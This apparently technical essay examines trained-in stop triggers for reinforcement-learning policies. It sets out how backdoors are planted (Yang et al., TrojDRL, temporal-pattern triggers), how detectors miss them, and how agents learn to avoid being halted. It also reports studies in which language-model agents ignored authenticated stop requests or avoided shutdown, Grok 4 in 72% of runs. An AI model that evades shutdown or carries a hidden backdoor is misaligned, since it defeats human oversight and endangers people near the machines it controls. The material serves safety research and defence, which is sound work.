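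Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models*, showed that a network can provide this memory. In what they presented as an attack, they trained two policies into one long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a recurrent network that learns which information to keep from step to step. The agent crosses a grid full of holes and sees only the three-by-three block of squares around it. Normally it should go to the top right corner, but if a coloured patch appears in its view for a single step, it should go to the top left corner instead, even though the patch never comes back.

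As in the 2019 method, the agent alternates between two environments during training. In the normal one, it earns +1 for reaching the top right corner and −1 for falling into a hole or otherwise doing the wrong thing. In the other, the patch appears at a random step, and from then on the reward depends on the top left corner instead. The training program more often picks the environment in which the agent is doing worse. Unlike in the 2019 method, the trigger appears in the middle of a task, so the agent practises switching from one behaviour to the other.

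Yang and colleagues trained the agent on a 17-by-17 grid with 30 holes, then tested it on other grids. The table shows success over 1,000 attempts, where success means reaching the correct corner.

| Grid | Ordinary agent, no trigger | Two-policy agent, no trigger | Two-policy agent, after trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 17, 30 holes | 96.3% | 94.8% | 93.4% |
| 7 × 7, 7 holes | 92.8% | 94.6% | 54.9% |
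| 27 × 27, 27 holes | 99.8% | 79.5% | 99.6% |
| 23 × 23, no holes | 100% | 0% | 100% |

On the grid it had trained on, the agent responded well to a trigger that lasted one step. The trigger would be a much less reliable way to stop an agent on other grids. On the small grid, the agent often failed after the trigger, possibly because the network's memory didn't have time to settle. On the empty 23-by-23 grid, it went to the hidden destination without any trigger, because an ordinary sequence of moves had changed the few memory cells that stored its goal. All 1,000 attempts on that grid were the same because there were no holes to vary, so they count as a single failure.

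Yang and colleagues also found the opposite error, in which the agent stopped acting on the trigger partway through and went back to its normal goal. In a halting mode, this error could make a stopped machine start moving again while somebody was standing next to it. They suggest training on more varied grids, or adding a large penalty for accidental activation, but expect the penalty to make the agent miss more genuine triggers. They also suggest a second trigger that returns the agent to normal, which an owner could use to restart a machine, but report no results for it.

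A latch, a variable that records whether the trigger has appeared, keeps the agent from forgetting it. *BACKDOORL* notes that a program with such a variable and an explicit branch would work perfectly, and rejects this design only because a user who inspected the program would notice it. An owner who wants to stop an agent on their own machine has no reason to hide the mechanism, so the explicit version is better there. But a thief could delete the branch from a stolen copy, or might have copied only the weights, which don't contain it.

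### Stopping is a task in itself

For many machines, doing nothing is dangerous. A drone or a two-legged robot will fall if its motors stop, and a delivery robot that brakes in the middle of a road isn't safe either. The policy therefore has to learn how to stop safely from any situation.

The owner can set this up by adding a mode $m$, either run or halt, to every ordinary state $s$. Let $q(s,a)$ be the probability that the full trigger arrives during a step in which the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. If the trigger doesn't itself affect how the machine moves, the transition probabilities of the extended MDP are

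$$\tilde P\big((s,m),a,(s',m')\big) = P(s,a,s') \times \begin{cases} 1-q(s,a) & \text{if } m=\text{run},\ m'=\text{run} \\ q(s,a) & \text{if } m=\text{run},\ m'=\text{halt} \\ 1 & \text{if } m=\text{halt},\ m'=\text{halt} \\ 0 & \text{if } m=\text{halt},\ m'=\text{run} \end{cases}$$

The last line makes the halt permanent until someone resets the machine from outside. The reward depends on the mode:

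$$\tilde R\big((s,m),a\big) = \begin{cases} R(s,a) & \text{if } m=\text{run} \\ R_{\text{stop}}(s,a) & \text{if } m=\text{halt} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a robot that makes one decision per second is crossing a road at two metres per second, with six metres left to cross, when the trigger arrives. Braking slows it by one metre per second every second. The owner sets $R_{\text{stop}}$ at −1 for each second the robot is moving, −10 for each second it stands still in the road, and 0 once it stands still anywhere else.

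If the robot brakes at once, it stops after two seconds with about four metres of road still ahead. With a discount factor of 0.99, and if nobody moves the robot, this has a value of about −982. If it carries on for three seconds and then brakes for two, it stops on the far pavement, with a value of about −4.9. A well-trained policy would therefore clear the road before stopping. If the trigger arrived while the robot was on the pavement, braking at once would be best, with a value of about −2. The right response depends on where the robot is, so a fixed command such as "speed zero" would sometimes be wrong.

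The owner would therefore need to trigger the halt at many random moments during training and test the stops as carefully as the robot's ordinary work. The policy also needs a record of its current mode, either from a latch that supplies $m$ as an extra input or in its own memory.

### Why not just use an emergency stop?

The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under power and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest but leaves the power on. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. A trained halt on its own is closest to category 2, because the policy can't disconnect the motors and has to keep issuing commands to hold the machine still.

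The bigger difference is that an emergency stop uses a separate circuit, so it doesn't depend on the policy. People mostly want to stop a machine when its policy is misbehaving, perhaps because of a damaged network or an unfamiliar situation. The same problem could easily disable a halt stored in the policy's weights. Further training could also erase the halt, as it could any other trained response.

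The two could still work together. The trained policy could first try to move the machine to a safe place, and a timer could cut the power if the machine were still moving after a set number of seconds. This would be a category 1 stop in which the policy handles only the first stage. The trigger would then be unnecessary, because the circuit could switch the mode directly.

A trained-in trigger is useful only when the owner can't access the hardware, as with a stolen copy. Even then it is weak, because the thief controls the sensor feed and can filter out strange states. The owner would therefore have to present a physical trigger in front of the machine. An imitation trained on the policy's ordinary behaviour would probably lack the halting mode.

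### What European law requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A trigger could in principle count as a similar procedure, since the article doesn't specify the technology. But the overseers would have to be able to use it, so a sequence known only to the developer wouldn't meet the requirement. The trigger would also have to leave the system in a safe state, which rules out halting a robot in the road.

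These duties don't apply yet. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 sets their start date as 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure. For AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

For most robots, the high-risk requirements will come from the Machinery Regulation instead of the AI Act. The amendment stops the AI Act's requirements from applying directly to machinery, according to a memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the European Commission to add them to the Machinery Regulation. Until it does, the Machinery Regulation's existing safety requirements apply. Manufacturers can also rely on standards written for the AI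 Act during this period, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*.

### Would the agent learn to avoid the trigger?

An agent can learn to avoid something only if its actions affect whether it happens. Nothing the agent does in CartPole makes its secret states more or less likely, so the 2019 training gives it no reason to avoid them.

A halt in the middle of work is different. Suppose the agent expects a return of 100 if it carries on and 20 if it halts. If an action would certainly prevent a halt that was otherwise certain, the agent would gain by taking it as long as the action cost less than 80. In general, lowering the chance of a halt by $p$ is worth

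$$p\,(V_{\text{run}} - V_{\text{halt}})$$

so avoiding a 10% risk is worth 8. A robot that learned from enough such episodes might turn its camera away from the place where the lights appear, or choose a route on which nobody can signal to it. It needn't have any concept of being switched off, because ordinary training would simply favour the actions that led to fewer halts.

Even a trigger that the agent can't influence changes its behaviour. If the agent earns +1 per step with a discount factor of 0.99, the stream is worth 100. Add a 1% chance per step of a halt worth nothing, and the value falls to

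$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.99 \times 0.99} \approx 50$$

The agent then acts as if its discount factor were about 0.98, so it favours quicker rewards. It would also favour routes on which a halt does little harm. This is useful for the delivery robot, which would spend less time in the road. But the same calculation also leads the agent to avoid the trigger.

One remedy is to give the agent a bonus reward for halting. In this example, a bonus of 80 would make halting and continuing equally good, but a bonus of 100 would make halting worth 120 and give the agent a reason to seek the trigger. The right bonus also changes with the agent's state. If the robot gets stuck and can expect only 30 from continuing, a bonus of 80 still makes halting worth 100, so the robot would gain 70 by getting itself halted. The bonus has to equal $V_{\text{run}}(s) - V_{\text{halt}}(s)$ in every state, and the training program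 can only estimate those values.

The 2019 rewards would cause this problem if the secret states could appear during ordinary work. The two tasks give equal rewards, so an agent that balanced the pole well would gain little by entering or avoiding the loop, but an agent whose pole was about to fall would get much more reward by entering it.

### Interruptions that don't affect what the agent learns

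*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proposes temporarily overriding the agent's actions instead of changing its observations. In its example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. This reduces the average reward for outdoor work to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner wanted the opposite.

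In their scheme, a stop signal such as a digitally signed message makes the agent follow a separate interruption policy, $\pi^{\text{INT}}$. If $I(s)$ indicates whether someone has asked for an interruption and $\theta$ is the probability that the request takes effect, the agent's action probabilities become

$$\theta I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a|s) + \big(1-\theta I(s)\big)\,\pi(a|s)$$

An agent is safely interruptible, roughly speaking, if it still learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again.

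Whether an agent learns to avoid being stopped depends on its learning algorithm. Suppose the best action in the next state is worth 100, the forced stop is worth 20, and interruptions happen half the time. Q-learning, the method behind a DQN, always uses the value of the best next action, which is 100. Sarsa, a related method, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes, which averages 60. An agent trained with Sarsa therefore learns to avoid states where interruptions are common. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't. They also prove that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it learns from an action its own policy would have chosen instead of the forced one.

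Q-learning's protection doesn't extend to Behzadan and Hsu's marked policy of 2019, even though that policy is a DQN, because their trigger is an observation. Once the agent perceives the trigger, it is in a different state, where even the best action is worth only 20. Q-learning then averages 100 and 20, as Sarsa does, and gets the same 60. The protection holds only if the stop acts on the agent from outside, and then a copy of the weights no longer includes the stop.

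The proof covers agents that keep their values in a table and try every action in every state indefinitely, but not neural networks. Interruptions must also sometimes fail during training, or the agent might never explore enough. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, an interruption succeeds with probability $1 - 1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps. After a million steps, it would still fail about 7% of the time, but the agent makes a new random draw at every step, so a person who kept pressing the button would soon succeed.

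Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust action probabilities directly, can easily be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, classifies policy-gradient methods, along with Sarsa, as unsafe but sometimes fixable. A2C and PPO are policy-gradient methods.

Ignoring interruptions also has a drawback, since an agent that learns as if it will never be halted has no reason to stay where halting is safe. Orseau and Armstrong recognise a version of this problem in scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown every night at 2 a.m., which the agent should prepare for. They suggest that such interruptions may need a completely different solution.

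### An agent that is unsure what people want

Safe interruptibility removes a reason to resist. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, look for a reason to cooperate. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. The robot's aim is to benefit the person, but it isn't sure how much its action is worth to them. Call that unknown value $U$, and let $\pi^H(U)$ be the probability that the person lets the robot go ahead. The advantage of waiting is

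$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi^H(U)\,U\big] - \max\big(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\big)$$

Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that its action is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching off has a value of 0. If the robot waits for a person who always judges correctly, that person will allow the action if it is good and block it if it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 6 and the robot does best by not disabling its off switch.

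The result still holds with a fair amount of human error. If the person decides wrongly 10% of the time, waiting is still worth 5, and it remains the best choice until the error rate reaches 40%. But a robot that is certain its action is worth +10 would lose 1 by waiting for the same person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot is sometimes right not to wait, and give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. This is dangerous if the robot is certain but wrong. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) criticises the assumptions behind the original treatment of human error and reworks the model as a full game.

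This approach would do little for the 2019 trigger. A CartPole agent gets a fixed reward of +1 per step and has no uncertainty about its goal for a stop to resolve. The game also includes only one person, while a stolen robot involves both an owner and a thief. The owner's halt gives the robot no information about whether its action was good for the thief it is serving, so even a robot uncertain about the thief's wishes would have no reason to allow the halt.

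### Training an agent not to mind when it stops

A third idea is to train the agent to have no preference about how long it runs. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested this in small grids where an agent collects coins before a fixed shutdown time. Each grid has a button that delays the shutdown. In one example, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 in the normal time, or a coin worth 4 if it presses the button. An agent trained in the usual way presses the button every time. Cullen and colleagues want the agent to press it at random, half the time, and to collect the best coin it can reach in either case.

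Their training method repeats the same grid many times and reduces the reward for run lengths the agent has already chosen often. In the $i$-th repetition, a coin worth $c$ earns

$$r = \lambda^{\,a - \frac{i-1}{k}}\left(\frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Here $a$ is the number of times the agent has already chosen this run length, $k$ is the number of possible lengths, $m$ is the most it could collect in a run of that length, and $\lambda$ is 0.9. Dividing by $m$ makes the coin worth 2 as good as the coin worth 4, since each is the best available for its length. If the agent chose the long run in its first two attempts, then in the third a long run earns 0.9 and a short one earns 1.11. The agent can't see or remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate, and its best policy is to choose at random.

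On new grids, the PPO and A2C agents collected about three quarters of the best possible value for the run length they chose, 11% and 18% more than agents trained in the usual way. Their randomness scores were 0.75 and 0.77, where 1 is an even split. (A steady split of 21% to 79% would score 0.75.)

It matters more whether such an agent would give something up to influence when it stops. In a later version, Cullen and colleagues gave two language models this choice. Training reduced the average probability of making the sacrifice from 0.62 to 0.30 in one model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in the other. A neutral agent would never make it, so training brought the models much closer to neutrality but didn't make them fully neutral.

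This approach fits a trained-in trigger best of the three, because the neutrality is in the weights and a copy would have it too. It would address the agent's incentive to avoid the trigger, which was worth up to 80 in the earlier example. The owner would still have to solve delivery, memory and the safe stop separately.

### The closest experiments so far

The kind of attack that Yang and colleagues and *BACKDOORL* describe, in which a trigger switches a policy to a different goal or makes it lose on purpose, is still the closest thing to a trained-in halt. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) uses trained-in triggers for helpful purposes, such as access control, but in language models rather than control policies. It leaves systems of agents and tools to future work, and calls for triggers that survive accidental overwriting by later fine-tuning but that authorised people can remove.

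*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether running language-model agents obey requests to stop, without training a secret trigger into them. It inserted the requests into recorded programming sessions and gave seven models a way to check each request's digital signature. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The highest rate for a single model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on command-line tasks. Some models confirmed that the signature was genuine but carried on anyway, often to finish the job.

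Without the signature check, the same model's failure rate on the same tasks rose to 47.5%. Biyani and colleagues also planted unauthorised stop requests in files that the agents read. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed genuine requests, stopped for 26 of 32 planted ones, while Qwen stopped for none. Yang and colleagues expected this trade-off in their much smaller network, where making the agent less likely to react by accident also makes it more likely to miss a real trigger.

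Researchers disagree about how much today's agents resist being stopped. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who warned thirteen language models that asking for the next maths problem would shut them down. Three of the models avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When plainly instructed to allow the shutdown, one of the three avoided it in 0% of runs, another in 2%, and the third, Grok 4, in 72%. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that the instruction overrode all others. Thorstad concludes that such results mostly show the need for clear requests, and are weak evidence that agents would resist when it mattered. He also warns that training agents to accept shutdown can make them worse at their work.

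An inexpensive first experiment on control policies could use the grid world of Yang and colleagues, replacing the hidden destination with a requirement to reach a safe square and stay there. Researchers would count missed stops, false stops and restarts on grids unlike those used in training. They could then add an action that blocks the trigger for a small reward penalty, and compare agents that practise halting in the middle of a task with agents that practise it only in separate episodes. If only the first group learned to block the trigger despite the penalty, the experiment would confirm that practising realistic halts also teaches an agent to avoid them.

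## Who else could use or abuse the trigger?

Anyone who controls a policy's training can use the 2019 method to plant harmful behaviour instead of a watermark. Behzadan and Hsu warn of this, giving the example of a self-driving policy trained to do something harmful when it meets a particular sequence of states. They add that fuzzing, or testing a program on many generated inputs, might never produce that sequence. An honest owner's trigger is also risky, because buyers can't easily tell it from sabotage and anyone who records a stop trigger may be able to use it.

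### The same mechanism, planted for a different reason

A trigger-based watermark is a backdoor that the owner planted for a legitimate purpose. The network's weights don't show who trained the response or why, so an inspector who finds that a policy always turns left at a certain pattern needs other evidence, such as the owner's dated commitment, to know whether the pattern is a watermark or an attack.

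In the same year as the watermark, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the harmful version in *TrojDRL*. They trained agents for six Atari games to misbehave when a small patch appeared in the corner of the screen. Altering 20,000 of the 80 million training states (0.025%) was enough to teach an agent one chosen wrong action. In Breakout, the backdoored agents lost a life an average of 20 to 26 steps after the patch appeared, while an ordinary agent shown the same patch lasted 723 steps. Without the patch, the backdoored agents lasted 621 to 741 steps and the ordinary one 613, so a test of normal play would not have revealed the backdoor. One version of the attack changed only the screens and rewards that the game sent to the agent, so a company that trains its own policy is still at risk if somebody else supplies the simulator.

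A trigger can consist entirely of observations that each look normal. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022) built such a trigger into an agent that assigns computing jobs to ten virtual machines, in *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The trigger was a relationship between four to six observations, such as a big rise followed by a smaller fall, each within narrow limits. Unlike the 2019 policy, the network had a memory, so it could respond to the whole pattern. It then made bad assignments for a set number of steps and went back to normal. Without the trigger, the agent achieved 97.8% of normal performance on average, and the trigger worked 97.5% of the time. Any customer who can send jobs to such a system could activate the trigger.

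The doctoral thesis *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vyas, 2025) adds attacks that happen after training. One edits the finished weights, and another flips bits in the memory of the computer that runs the policy. Trusting the people who trained a policy is therefore not enough to rule out a backdoor.

### How well can a buyer find a backdoor?

Behzadan and Hsu thought that activation clustering might detect backdoors like theirs. This method groups a network's internal responses to its training data, and looks for a group in which the network reaches the usual output in an unusual way. It failed when Kiourti and colleagues tried it on one of their backdoored agents. They attribute this to the tiny number of altered states, but the method also struggled when they raised the share of altered states to 10%. A buyer usually couldn't run the test anyway, because it requires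 the training data.

Newer methods do better. The three recent methods in the table come from *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026), *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) and *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026). A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Instead of this score, *Plan2Cleanse* reports how often a search found a working trigger.

| Method | What it looks for | Result |
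|---|---|---|
| Neural Watchdog (Vyas) | unusual activity inside the network | score of up to 0.98 in a small grid world |
| Plan2Cleanse | input sequences that lower the agent's reward | trigger found in 73.5% to 99.7% of searches, depending on the task |
| BehaviorGuard | unusual action probabilities | score above 0.90 on Atari games |
| PolicyGuard | unusual combinations of state and action | average score of about 0.86 over seven games |

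None of these results would let a buyer conclude that a policy has no hidden trigger. Plan2Cleanse did worst on a mobile network controller that responded to its trigger only rarely, and its designers acknowledge that the search can miss rare triggers. In a test against one recent attack, PolicyGuard missed 20% to 25% of the triggered steps and raised a false alarm on about 10% of normal ones, which would mean about two false alarms a second for a robot that makes 20 decisions a second.

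Moving the backdoor out of the network defeats several older detectors. Guo and Huang put the harmful behaviour in a separate policy and used an ordinary "if" statement to switch to it when the trigger appeared. Scores for four of the six methods they compared fell to about 0.5, while PolicyGuard still scored about 0.87. Anyone who could read the program would easily find the "if" statement, so a buyer gains a lot from seeing the code as well as testing the behaviour.

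The published numbers are also hard to compare. Plan2Cleanse reports that it could not reproduce the results of SHINE, a leading defence, even with the official code and several emails to SHINE's first author. In the BehaviorGuard experiments, however, SHINE had the best score on the backdoored version of Breakout.

### Cleaning a policy can also remove its watermark

A defence that blocks unwanted triggers cannot distinguish them from the owner's. Vyas tested one that records normal states, finds the main ways they vary, and strips everything else from each new input before the policy receives it. In Breakout, it removed a white square from the corner of the screen once it had about 21,000 normal states to learn from. It would probably also remove a watermark made of equally strange screens.

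The defence never removed Vyas's own trigger, a missing brick, because missing bricks are a normal part of the game. A watermark in ordinary states, like the one Chen, Guo and colleagues proposed in 2021, should survive it for the same reason. The 2019 CartPole mark should also survive, because all four CartPole inputs vary in normal play and the defence would have nothing to strip out. A simple check on the cart's position would block that mark much better.

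BehaviorGuard would be a bigger problem for a trained-in halt. At each step, it calculates how far the policy's action probabilities are from their usual values:

$$\text{drift} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_k \left( \frac{p_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k} \right)^2$$

Here $p_k$ is the current probability of action $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean runs. BehaviorGuard starts to intervene after five steps in a row with drift above the level that only 5% of clean steps exceed. About half the time, it then replaces the policy's action with the most common action at that point in a clean run.

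Suppose a delivery robot's policy can either drive or brake, always gives one of the two actions a probability of 1, and brakes on 4% of steps. The drift is then 24 when it brakes and 0.04 when it drives. If somebody triggers a halt that takes more than four steps, BehaviorGuard will override about half of the remaining braking commands, usually with "drive". It would also interfere with a long ordinary stop. A CartPole policy that pushes left and right equally often always has a drift of exactly 1, so BehaviorGuard would not detect the 2019 watermark.

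Plan2Cleanse would also treat a halt as an attack, since halting lowers the reward. When it detects a trigger, it simulates several alternative actions and chooses the one with the highest predicted return, which will usually mean continuing the task. In a game between two simulated humanoids, this raised a backdoored agent's win rate from 35% to 53%. An operator who installed either defence in good faith could disable the owner's stop trigger without knowing it existed.

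### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better detectors may not solve the buyer's problem. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in a classifier so well that no efficient test will find it. In one design, an inspiration for *LoRo-Mark*, a digital signature check runs alongside the normal model. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, and the model behaves normally on every input without one. A tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to see the backdoor work.

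The proof assumes that the tester has limited computing power and that nobody can forge the signatures. Someone who could read that model's network might still spot the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues have a second result for testers who can read the weights, but it covers only certain simple networks whose first layer consists of random weights. For one of these, it also assumes that sparse principal component analysis, the task of finding a faint pattern in a few dimensions of noisy data, is as hard as researchers believe.

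The theorems are about classifiers, so they don't show that any particular robot policy could hide such a backdoor. The input also needs room for a signature. A common type takes 512 bits, which would fit easily in a camera image but not in a CartPole state, which has only 128 bits when stored as four 32-bit numbers.

A seller wants a mark that a thief can't find, but a buyer can't find it either and so can't rule out that it does something harmful. If the seller reveals one trigger, the buyer can check what it does but still can't tell whether there is a second. The buyer can get better protection by limiting what the policy can do, for example with a separate speed limiter that works whatever the network outputs. Altering the inputs slightly may also block a trigger that relies on a hidden signature, since a single wrong bit invalidates the signature, but this would disable a legitimate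 mark of the same kind too.

### Using a stop trigger gives it away

A fixed trigger stays secret only until somebody uses it where others can record it. If an owner tests a suspect policy through the thief's service, the thief can log the secret states. If a robot halts at a series of coloured lights, a passer-by can film the lights and play them back later to stop it. The attacker doesn't need to understand the network or know which part of the recording matters.

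All copies of a policy have the same weights and therefore the same trigger. If an owner used it to stop one stolen robot, a witness who recorded it could replay it to stop every other robot running that policy, including those of paying customers. Even if the owner trained a separate policy with its own trigger for each customer, a customer's 500 robots would still all stop for the same recording.

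Changing the trigger after each use would require retraining the policy and installing it on every machine. The stolen copies would keep the old trigger, which the thief would by then know how to filter out.

### A stop command that can't be replayed

Ordinary cryptography solves the replay problem. A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag computed from a message and a secret key, and without the key nobody can feasibly work out the right tag for a new message. To prevent replays, the machine also supplies a nonce, a random number that it uses only once:

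1. Machine $i$ sends its identity and a new nonce, $N$, to the control centre.
2. To stop the machine, the control centre returns the tag $t = \text{MAC}(K_i,\ \text{stop} \,\|\, i \,\|\, N)$, where $K_i$ is that machine's key and $\|$ means that the parts are joined together.
3. The machine computes the tag for itself. If the two match, it discards the nonce and stops.

A recording of this exchange cannot be used to stop the machine again, because the next stop will need the tag for a different nonce. It also cannot be used to stop other machines, because they have different keys. If the control centre uses digital signatures instead of MACs, the machine only has to store a public key, so a thief who takes it apart finds nothing that could be used to stop others.

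An attacker can still block the message. The machine could guard against this by stopping whenever it has received no signal from the control centre for a set time, but then anyone with a radio jammer could stop it, and losing the signal in a long tunnel could stop it too. The right choice depends on whether an unwanted stop or a missed one would do more harm.

The check should run in ordinary software, because a DQN trained by trial and error can't realistically learn to compute a MAC. Like a software latch, it therefore works only on machines whose software the owner still controls. A fixed pattern in the weights also works on stolen copies, but anyone who has recorded the pattern can replay it.

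### How LoRo-Mark uses an authentication code

*LoRo-Mark* (September 2026) applies part of this design to watermarks for language-model agents. It covers the case where a thief resells access to somebody else's agent under a new name while the agent still runs on the owner's system. The owner can therefore rely on a software check that the thief can't remove.

To test a suspect service, the owner writes a normal-looking request, such as a travel booking, computes its message authentication code (MAC), and encodes the MAC in details like the budget or the date. The software around the language model checks every request before the model receives it. If the MAC is valid, the agent follows a special branch in which its choices of action spell out a copyright message. The agent handles all other requests as usual.

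None of 10,000 normal requests set off the special branch, and the agent scored the same on ordinary tasks with and without the watermark. Two alternative methods, which change the agent's normal choices, reduced the share of requests it fulfilled by about 10% to 17%.

The chance of an accidental match depends on how many bits of tag fit in the request. With 14 bits it should be $2^{-14}$, or about one in 16,000, and the measured rate was one in 20,000. If a robot checked 20 random inputs a second for a stop command, it would stop by accident about 105 times a day with a 14-bit tag, about once in seven years with a 32-bit tag, and practically never with a 64-bit tag.

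The thief can also alter the list of actions that customers see. LoRo-Mark therefore repeats its 104-bit message three times over 52 steps. The owner recovered the message in 88% of tests with a tenth of the steps replaced, but in only 34% with a fifth replaced.

LoRo-Mark would need changes to be safe as a stop command. Its tag depends only on the request and the key, with no nonce, so anyone who records a valid request can send it again. In watermarking, replaying a request only makes the agent reveal its mark again. The deployed agent also has to store the secret keys, which is reasonable on the owner's servers, but someone who extracted them from a robot could create new valid commands.

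### Disputes over machines that others can switch off

Manufacturers can already disable some machines without a trigger in a neural network, and the arguments about this are a good guide to how buyers might react to such a trigger. In 2022, several trains made by the Polish company Newag would not start after an independent workshop had serviced them. The workshop hired three members of the security research group Dragon Sector, who reported in 2023 that the control software contained undocumented conditions for locking the trains. In one version, these included the locations of rival workshops. The researchers also found that a secret combination of controls in the driver's cab unlocked the trains. Newag denied installing the locks, argued that tampering with train software was dangerous, and sued the workshop and the researchers.

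A remote connection with an open, useful purpose can raise the same worry. In 2025, Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo area in Norway, tested an electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong. It found that Yutong could reach the battery and power systems remotely for updates and diagnostics, and could in theory use this access to stop the bus. Ruter did not report that Yutong had ever done so, and Yutong said that it followed local law. Remote updates let a manufacturer fix a fault without recalling every bus, but the operator must then trust the manufacturer not to misuse its access and to keep intruders out of its systems.

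Nvidia rejected kill switches in August 2025, when Chinese officials suspected its chips of containing them and some American policymakers wanted to require them. Supporters wanted to use them to disable chips smuggled past export controls. David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, replied that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent weakness for hackers to exploit. He accepted tools that the user knows about and controls, such as remote wipe for a stolen phone. Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips without kill switches, but the security argument doesn't depend on that. The argument is even stronger for a fixed trigger, because the owner can't change it after a leak.

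### What to tell buyers, and who pays for a false stop

A seller can describe an authenticated stop in full and keep only the key secret. The contract can state who may use the stop, when, and what happens if the seller goes out of business. The buyer can test it as often as needed and log every use. A seller can also disclose that a fixed trigger exists, but can't demonstrate it without giving the buyer a recording that works on everybody else's copy. If the seller says nothing, the buyer may install a defence that removes the trigger or, like the Polish workshop, find it and conclude that it is sabotage.

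A false stop could come from a chance match, a replayed recording or an owner who stops the wrong machine. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a person injured by a robot's sudden stop could claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence, but would have to show that the product was defective. The manufacturer would struggle to argue that the robot was safe if anyone with a video of the trigger could stop it. The directive doesn't compensate a business for lost working time alone, so a warehouse whose robots all stopped for a day would have to claim under its contract or national law.

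Stopping a stolen machine is risky for the owner too. The thief may have put the policy in a different vehicle, where the halt it was trained to perform isn't safe, and a bystander could be hurt. The theft wouldn't necessarily excuse an owner who deliberately sent the stop signal without knowing where the machine was or what it was doing.
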